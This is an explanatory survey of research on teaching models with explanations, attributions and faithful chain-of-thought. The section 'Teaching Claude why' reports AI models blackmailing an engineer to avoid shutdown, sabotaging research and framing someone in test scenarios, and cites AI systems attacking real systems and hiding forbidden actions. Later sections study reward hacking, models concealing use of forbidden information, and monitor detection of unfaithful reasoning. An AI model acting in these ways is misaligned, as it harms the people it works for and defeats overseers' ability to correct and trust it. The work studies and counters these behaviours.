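Shuffled explanations made results worse on all three measures. They should have helped if explanations worked only by giving the model more to do and so preventing it from memorising the data. The differences are only a few points, and the hard set has just 333 examples, but three other models showed a similar pattern.

Relevant explanations could also lower accuracy. For a common-sense question about where to get a dog if you don't have one, the training data include an explanation of why a pet store is the right answer, another of why the other options are wrong, and a paragraph that does both. With 1,000 examples, explaining the right answer raised the largest BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explaining the wrong options lowered it by 4.1 points, and the combined paragraph lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations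 to the length of the short ones didn't help. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that a model learns more from text closely related to the right answer. In the dog example, the explanation of the wrong options includes a definition of a rug. Such an explanation might get good marks from a grader that checks validity and still be poor training material.

The disagreement with Ludan and colleagues may come from the planted cues or from model size, since GPT-3 was far larger than any of the six models. Both teams found that larger models tended to benefit more, so results from models with under a billion parameters may understate how much explanations can help current models.

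### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has run a related test on more recent models, using reasons for conduct instead of solutions to problems. It found in 2025 that leading models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this, and measured the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

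The first training cases resembled the test. Claude generated dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, and a judge model kept only the responses in which the AI did not do so. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

This filter selected responses by outcome, so it let through some that ignored the opportunity to misbehave. The team then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and work openly within society's rules. They removed the instruction before training and applied the same filter. The new responses were more likely to discuss why the action would be wrong. In one, the AI notes that changing performance data would falsify records, then plans to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about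 3%.

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude wrote these examples in stages, much like the critique and revision above. It drafted a scenario, reviewed and improved it, and drafted a response. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the response to fit.

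| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

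The advice achieved the same result as the cases with about 1/28 as much text. Almost all of its benefit depended on the final rewrite. Skipping the scenario improvements raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

Success on the three scenarios might not carry over to other situations, so the team also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness on a larger scale. Anthropic had trained it on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

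In all of this work, the model learned to give reasons by imitating examples, and nobody graded the reasons it gave. The datasets contained no private reasoning, so the reasons were part of what the user would see.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The added instructions told the AI to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so they could have changed its attitude as well as its explanations. The results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so having more examples was not the cause. A clearer test would be to delete the ethical discussion from the better responses, keep the actions, and train another copy of the model on what was left. If misconduct rose from 3% towards 15%, the written reasons would account for most of the improvement.

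### How far such training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on texts less similar to the test, namely documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories also contain reasons, because they narrate a character's decisions. Together these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) also reports that teaching models the content of a specification like this constitution improves how later alignment training generalises.

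OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. It compares training on documents about well-behaved AIs with training on documents about badly behaved ones. Models trained on either set scored similarly on tests of realistic chats and tasks. The documents about badly behaved AIs did make the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. OpenAI calls these early negative results. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, any of which could explain the difference in their results.

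Anthropic's view had also become more cautious by December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

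This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that training on advice carried over better than training on cases resembling the test, but did not show that it carried over everywhere. Still, Anthropic had used the newer methods on every model released since Opus 4.5, so the remark is a reason to doubt that those methods solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect them to, and say, for example, that teaching reasons in this way would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

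## Grading which parts of the input a model relies on

Many models give no written reasons to correct. For example, an image classifier that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased returns only a label. Developers can still calculate which parts of the photograph influenced that label, and grade this attribution instead. A person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. These marks carry less information than a worked solution, because a person can use them to steer a model away from the background of a photograph but not to explain what a brown spot on the leaf means.

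### A penalty on input gradients

In their 2017 method, Ross and colleagues used the gradient for each input feature as its attribution. The person's marks form a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here x_nd is the value of feature d in example n, ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k, y_nk is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the θ_i are the model's weights.

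The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which depends only on the label, much like an outcome reward. The second squares the gradient for each marked feature, so unmarked features add no penalty. The third discourages large weights. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients on irrelevant features because they could not know how large the relevant ones should be. A good model's output may hardly change with a relevant feature when its prediction is already near certain.

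Suppose a model has to tell 7s from 3s using two features, the digit's shape and a misleading cue. In training, both equal 1 for every 7 and −1 for every 3. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A person has marked the cue as irrelevant. Three possible models compare as follows:

| Weight on shape | Weight on cue | Prediction error | Squared gradient on the cue | Sum of squared weights | Probability of the right answer if the cue is reversed |
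|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.32 | 4 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 4 | 88% |

All three models give the right answer a probability of 88% in training, so they have the same prediction error. The weight penalty is lowest for the middle model, which still relies on the cue for half of its decision. Only the gradient term is lowest for the model that ignores the cue.

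Developers can't choose λ₁ in the usual way, by checking accuracy on held-out examples, because those examples usually contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

The method was tested on handwritten digits with a small grey square added to a corner of each image. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in testing it was random. Without a mask, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares masked, test accuracy was about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits.

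A person may not need to mark every example. In another test, on tiny coloured images, two rules both gave the right label, and without a penalty the network always learned the one about the corner pixels. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule. Marking 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also tried a method that didn't need marks. They trained one network, masked the parts of the input it had relied on most, and trained another. On the digits with grey squares, one round restored normal accuracy, although some later networks began to use the squares again. An expert still has to examine the resulting networks and choose the one that relies on the most appropriate parts of the input.

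### Sensitivity between the training examples

In the two-feature example, a weight of zero rules out the cue everywhere, but a neural network can be insensitive to a cue at every training example and still respond to it elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues showed this with a small network and two features in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). The gradient penalty made the boundary between the classes run in the right direction at each training point, but the boundary curved between those points. Strong smoothing, which makes a model's output change more gradually, straightened the boundary, but smoothing also limits what the model can learn from the relevant features.

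Heo and colleagues instead alter the marked part of the input and train the model to give the right label anyway, if possible under the most damaging alteration. This becomes difficult when the marked region is large, because there are many ways to alter it. They work out a simple case in which D marked features each reveal the answer exactly, and one legitimate feature reveals it with some noise (a variance of 1/K). When training uses random alterations, the legitimate feature receives a share K/(K + D) of the total weight. With K = 10, that share is 91% for one marked feature and 9% for 100.

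The gradient penalty and worst-case alterations work better together. In a harder version of the digit test, where the misleading cue filled half the image and could be on either side, ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, the gradient penalty alone 72.5%, worst-case alterations alone 67.6%, and the combination 96.9%.

The trade-offs were worse on photographs of skin. About half of the harmless lesions in the dataset had a coloured patch beside them, and ordinary networks used the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method reached 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. A clinic might reasonably prefer the ordinary network because it missed fewer cancers.

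### Correcting a model in rounds

A person who marks inputs before training has to guess which shortcuts the model will find. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, let the person see the model's attributions first. In each round, the program picks an example and shows the person the model's prediction and the parts of the input that influenced it most. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but depends on the wrong parts of the input, the person marks those parts. The program then retrains the model and starts another round.

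The marks can be used in a gradient penalty, or the program can turn them into counterexamples, which are copies of the input with the same label but random values in the marked part. A model that relies on that part will do badly on the copies. Counterexamples also work for models without computable gradients.

Schramowski and colleagues tried this on small pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. A program simulated the user's corrections without error.

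They then worked with plant scientists on sugar beet leaves, some of which had a fungal disease. A network classified the leaves with 99% accuracy from images that record many wavelengths of light, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Its attributions showed that it identified diseased leaves mostly from the gel under them, which reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a classification, and the team retrained the network with every background masked.

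| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did worse only where the shortcut still worked. A second network, which used ordinary colour images, still relied partly on the background under every setting the team tried.

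The physiologist gave one rule for all the images, so this was closer to a single correction than a conversation. Schramowski and colleagues leave open how many rounds of correction a real user would need. The method also assumes that the attributions are faithful and the user's corrections are right, though even experts don't always know why a label is correct.

### Supervising attention with human explanations

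Language models such as BERT contain *attention weights*, numbers that set how much information the model takes from each word at a given point. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and the weights in each set add up to 1. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used people's explanations to set targets for the weights. The task was again to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

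One pair of sentences describes a wet dog swimming and a dog asleep in bed. The human explanation is that a dog can't sleep while it swims. The important words are therefore "dog" in each sentence, "swims" and "sleeping", and each gets a target of 0.25. Every other word gets 0. Training minimises

prediction error + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

where a_hi is the attention that head h pays to word i, d_i is the target and H is the number of supervised heads. If a head gives 0.4 to a full stop and 0.15 to each important word, its penalty before weighting is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.20. Supervising three of the twelve heads in the last layer worked best, probably because heads do different jobs.

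Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs and averaged the results over 25 runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | With attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs like the training data | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Hard pairs, on which a common shortcut fails | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Pairs from other kinds of text (MNLI) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Pairs built to defeat rules of thumb about word order and overlap (HANS) | 56.8% | 58.4% |
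| Pairs that people wrote to fool models (ANLI) | 31.8% | 31.4% |

The gains are small but extend to several kinds of unfamiliar data, and accuracy on familiar data did not fall. The result for HANS is the least certain because it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that human marks made attention easier for people to accept as an explanation, but that some instructions to annotators about what to mark might lower accuracy.

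### Showing a model what to look at

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that penalising a model for wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach it the right ones. A developer who already knows about a misleading cue could remove it from the data instead. They also think adding the two losses together causes problems, because the losses may push the model's weights in opposite directions.

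In this method, a person highlights a small region that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two otherwise identical species of bird. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the whole network on the labels. The second runs the network on the image with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, then trains a small added layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of the highlighted region.

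To find out what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri trained them on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. Each figure is an average over 30 networks:

| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

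Networks trained on 50 drawings with the new method also gave the same answer as one another 92.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for networks trained on labels alone. This suggests that the networks trained with the new method had learned the same rule. But the method had little or no advantage with 1,000 drawings of which only a tenth were foxes, where all the methods scored between 82% and 84%.

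Tao and Shokri put the cost of highlighting a region at about 3.6 cents per image and the cost of labelling an image at 1.2 cents. If an explained image incurs both costs, it has to replace more than four labelled ones to save money. They found that explanations reduced the number of images needed by a factor of between three and ten, so whether they save money depends on the task. They tested small networks choosing between two classes, and did not include randomly placed highlights in their comparisons.

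### The random-mark control

That missing comparison matters because a penalty on attributions both gives the model information about which parts of the input are relevant and makes the training data harder to fit. The second effect can help by itself, since a model that fits its training data less closely may pick up fewer shortcuts. Ross and colleagues themselves noted that a mask covering every feature can improve generalisation. Researchers can separate the effects by replacing the person's marks with random ones, because any gain that remains can't come from the person's knowledge.

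Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often ignore the photograph and give the most common answer for that type of question. The researchers used a test in which the common answers differ from those in training, so this habit fails. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points by training models to rely on regions that people considered important.

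Random regions worked as well as human-marked ones. HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with human marks, 48.0% with marks on the irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random marks. Accuracy was still 48.1% when the program drew new random regions on every pass through the data, which left the model nothing consistent to learn about where to look. SCR showed the same pattern. The HINT models trained with human and random marks also mostly got the same questions right and wrong.

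Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties helped by making the models rely less on the common answers. With HINT and human marks, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% on the training data, and from 64.4% to 61.3% on a test where the common answers stayed the same. To confirm this explanation, they dropped the marks and, alongside normal training, trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the examples. This method reached 48.9%. Human marks made the model rely on relevant regions somewhat more often than random marks did, but accuracy was no higher.

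*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for text. The researchers supervised attention using either the words that people had highlighted or an equal number of random words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. On sentiment, hate speech and political stance, random words often helped about as much. When they shuffled the labels, so that a model could only memorise them, ordinary models eventually began to do so, but models with either kind of attention supervision did not. This supports the idea that the penalty mainly acts as noise.

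### What defenders can answer

The strongest reply is *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which passes the same control using random marks. It trains models to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be unsure when they see only unimportant regions, and to have attributions that match people's marks and are small elsewhere. On questions about computer-generated scenes, human marks raised accuracy when the distribution of answers shifted, while random marks lowered it. With human marks, accuracy on the unshifted test also rose, from 71.4% to 72.8%, so the improvement did not come from fitting familiar data less well. Gains were smaller on two sets of real photographs. The earlier methods retested in the paper, including HINT and SCR, mostly failed to beat a model trained without marks.

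Stacey and colleagues had also run a control, in which they shuffled the attention targets within each sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues found a benefit from human marks when they planted a strong cue. They took 500 film reviews and, in some of them, changed the punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. The table gives their results for BERT with a squared-error penalty, alongside the other controls:

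| Experiment and test | No marks | Random or shuffled marks | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues: photographs, shifted answers | 40.1 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Stacey and colleagues: hard sentence pairs | 79.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Ying and colleagues: generated scenes, shifted answers | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues: cue in 25% of training reviews, reversed in the test | 7 | 9 | 27 |
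| Herrewijnen and colleagues: cue in 75% of training reviews, absent from the test | 55 | 57 | 83 |

The first three rows give accuracy and the last two give F1 scores, all out of 100. The difference between the first two columns estimates the general effect of the penalty, and the difference between the last two estimates what the human marks add. Where random marks lower the score, the second difference overstates the benefit of human marks, so human marks should also score higher than no marks. They do in every row, though in the first row nearly all of the gain comes from the general effect of the penalty.

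The film reviews are a particularly fair test because the randomly marked words never included the planted punctuation. Both human and random marks therefore drew attention away from the punctuation, but only the human marks helped much. The model still followed the punctuation most of the time, as shown by its score of 27 on reversed cues. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, human marks beat random ones under some penalties but not others.

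Defenders can also question the test that Shrestha and colleagues used. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) measured whether models relied on the relevant part of the image for each question. On that same test, models gave more than twice as many right answers without relying on the relevant part as they did when relying on it. If models can pass without using the right part of the image, the test can't show much about the value of training them to use it. This weakens both the case against human marks and the original claims for HINT and SCR equally.

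It remains unclear whether human marks help by making models rely on what people marked. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that greater reliance on human-marked words did not predict better accuracy on unfamiliar text, and that forcing this reliance could lower that accuracy. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, training changed the attention weights but not a separate attribution based on removing words. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, the most accurate model's attributions matched people's marks less well than those of the model trained without marks (correlations of 0.23 and 0.29).

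Ying and colleagues suggest that the match matters only when the attribution is faithful. When the attribution was faithful, answers with the best match were right about 90% of the time, and those with the worst match about 12.5% of the time. When it was unfaithful, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. But once the researchers knew a model's ordinary accuracy, measuring whether it used the right regions did not help them better predict its accuracy under shifted answers.

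The random control is a useful first step for a developer deciding whether to pay annotators, because it needs none. If random marks give most of the hoped-for gain, a cheaper form of regularisation may work as well as human marks. Human marks are most likely to improve on random ones when the data contain a strong misleading cue that the developer can't easily remove.

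## Checking that the stated reasons drive the answer

Unlike attributions, written reasons may have nothing to do with how a model got its answer. For example, a model may recall that 16/64 is 1/4 and then write out a proper division. A step grader or a checklist would give that division full marks. To detect this, researchers change the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

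### Three tests

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a version in which researchers stop the text after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If further sentences don't change the answer, the model had probably already settled on it. The paper notes that such reasoning can still be faithful. A model that works out 64 ÷ 16 internally and then describes that division gives an accurate account, even though cutting the account short doesn't change the answer.

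Another test changes a cue in the question. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question where A is wrong. If the model answers A only when the sentence is present, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. This version misses cases where the model would have chosen A without the sentence. For their evaluation, they therefore pointed the cue at two different options in turn and checked whether the answer changed with it.

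How often a model's explanation mentions such an influence depends on the model and the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 35.5% for one kind of social pressure to 79.4% for a hint that involved breaking rules.

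*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments with three small models, the cue test marked at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful, but replacing those explanations with three dots often changed the answer, so the text had affected it. When one model had 16 attempts at each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor cue was close to 90%. A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 90% if the attempts were independent, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous cues.

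The remaining test asks another model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. If it can't, the reasoning leaves out something essential. The table shows what this test and the cutting test would find for four explanations of why 16/64 is 1/4:

| What the model writes | How it gets the answer | Does cutting the text short change the answer? | Can another model recover the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
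| Divides both numbers by 16 | By writing out the division | Yes | Yes |
| Divides both numbers by 16 | By recalling it | No | Yes |
| "Remove the common factors" | By recalling it | No | No |
| Cancels the 6s | By writing out the cancelling | Yes | Yes |

The first and last explanations get the same results because neither test checks whether the reasoning is valid.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

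In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turn these two tests into scores. They define the causal importance of a piece of reasoning as

(1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, p_k is the probability that the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the same probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

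JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that two models answer 1/4, and that a program measures the probability of this answer at four points instead of after every token:

| Share of the reasoning the model has written | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer in the text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
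| Recalls the answer | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Less than 0.001 |

For the first model, the divergences are 0.53, 0.40, 0.09 and 0, which average about 0.25. Even a model that depends heavily on its reasoning will score well below 1, because the divergence shrinks as the text nears its end.

To measure sufficiency, a program deletes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning "16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4" scores 1 because it leads to 1/4 either way. "Divide both numbers by their greatest common factor" scores 0 because GPT-4o mini needs the question to get 1/4.

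### What outcome rewards did to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 puzzle tasks, including geometry, sudoku and rearranging tables of numbers. Each task had 20,000 examples and an outcome reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason.

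On a task with a series of operations on a table of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. Another model's reasoning for a logic puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

An outcome reward does not penalise vague reasoning if the model can find the answer without writing anything useful. Wen and colleagues' theorem that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning does not apply in this case, because it assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

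To test this explanation, the team trained more copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned first were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the copies that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. The model probably could not make such large gains without using its reasoning. When accuracy rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. The 50-point threshold is approximate, since both measures also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on these problems, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.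 Outcome training therefore seems to do less harm to reasoning on hard mathematics than on puzzles that a model can learn to solve directly.

Models with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose with 7 billion. Using a different model to judge sufficiency hardly changed the results.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models with outcome rewards on several kinds of data and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's performance usually improved in the first 300 training steps, especially with instruction-following data, then improved more slowly or declined. Higher model accuracy did not reliably go with better monitoring. They attribute the early gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to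 the prompt, not to greater reliance on the reasoning.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions as if for a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions but left out the final answers, then trained it with the usual outcome reward. The approximate scores at the end were:

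| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of them. Reasoning was therefore useful on these tasks, but the model had learned to get some answers right without it, and an outcome reward alone did not lead it to the better method.

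The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

The team measured causal importance at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token to save computation. A reward weight of 1 worked best for each measure. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other too. Final accuracy held up in three further runs with the causal importance reward, although the model learned more slowly at first. When the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra reward did not reliably help it find any.

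With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a clear argument can get as much reward as a right answer with no argument. Li and colleagues' results on combined rewards suggest that this could lead a model to give fewer right answers, but that did not happen here.

A model could also raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. The team therefore tested the trained models with a stricter version of the score that deletes any restatement of the question as well as the answer. Sufficiency still improved. According to a judge model, the reasoning after training contained more concrete steps and calculations.

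### What these measures miss

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid, and one of the paper's examples of improved reasoning is a false positive. The task is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After outcome training, the model treated the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Another model could easily recover the answer from this working, so the working could get full marks for sufficiency.

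Rewarding models for causal importance or sufficiency did not prevent nonsensical or uninformative reasoning either. On a puzzle about how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, a model rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with unexplained numbers, such as 992 and 210, and answered 557. A model rewarded for sufficiency still wrote little more than the rules when solving a small sudoku.

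Sufficiency also compares the second model's two answers with each other, not with the solver's answer. By the formula, reasoning that led the second model to the same wrong answer twice would score 1.

An explanation can also score high on both measures while omitting something that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint could change an answer partly by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, the model might argue carefully for the professor's choice and then rely on that argument. Cutting the reasoning short would change the answer, and another model could recover the answer from the full reasoning, but a reader would not learn why the model had argued for that option.

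### When a reward model prefers a fabricated explanation

Training can encourage such omissions. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a model algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, but told it not to use those solutions. They also asked it to choose between male and female pronouns in sentences that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. A reward model trained to imitate people's preferences scored the responses. It had access to the explanation but could not determine whether the model had used the forbidden information.

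In a preliminary test with written examples, the reward model gave high scores to right answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to right answers that admitted using it. When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the solution, the reward model scored both kinds highly. The instruction had therefore created a reason to hide use of the solution.

The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, used the solution anyway. It got 75.2% of the algebra problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.4% without it, but only 2.7% of its responses acknowledged using it. Choosing the response the reward model scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy to 93.6% and lowered that share to 1.7%. Much of the rise in accuracy came from selecting better answers in general, since accuracy without the solution also rose, to 78.6%. The effect was clearer for pronouns, where naming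 the profession increased stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points before selection and by 20.9 points after it, while acknowledgements rose much less.

Ferreira and colleagues then told the reward model what had influenced the answer. For each response, they ran the model again without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter rule added the sentence only if the original answer was right (or stereotyped) and the new one was not. The table shows the results of choosing from 16 responses:

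| What the reward model reads | Right answers, algebra | Stereotyped answers, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Response alone | 93.6% | 72.4% |
| Response, with a warning if the answer changed | 92.3% | 65.7% |
| Response, with a warning under the stricter rule | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Response alone, when the forbidden information was missing from the prompt | 78.6% | 51.5% |

A lower figure is better here because it means the chosen responses relied less on the forbidden information. The stricter rule removed 41% of that information's effect on the algebra problems and 71% on the pronouns. The looser rule removed less, probably because answers also vary by chance, which made some of its warnings wrong. Adding the same warning to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the information in the warnings and not just their wording.

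The team also fine-tuned the model to prefer the response the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, but the explanation did not mention that information. With one reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task was 13.7% before training, 20.8% after ordinary training and 12.3% after training with warnings under the stricter rule. On the algebra problems, the shares were 24.8%, 27.2% and 23.6%.

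These warnings discourage the use of forbidden information more than they encourage honesty. A response received the same warning whether or not the model had already admitted the influence. On the algebra problems, only 1.8% of the chosen responses contained an admission under the stricter rule, almost the same share as without warnings. The method also requires developers to know which information is forbidden and to be able to remove it. That was easy in these two experiments but would be harder for a shortcut that nobody has identified.

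### Training models to admit an influence

Developers can also reward the admission itself. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this by testing whether the reasoning helps another model predict behaviour:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer to the version without it.
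3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue influenced it. It can try up to ten times.
4. Training makes the reasoning that gave a correct prediction more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

Claiming an influence that did not exist does not raise the model's reward, because the second model would then wrongly predict that the first model's answer would change. Following the cue does not lower the reward either, as long as the explanation discloses it.

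In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model said no and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then said no. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the model said yes.

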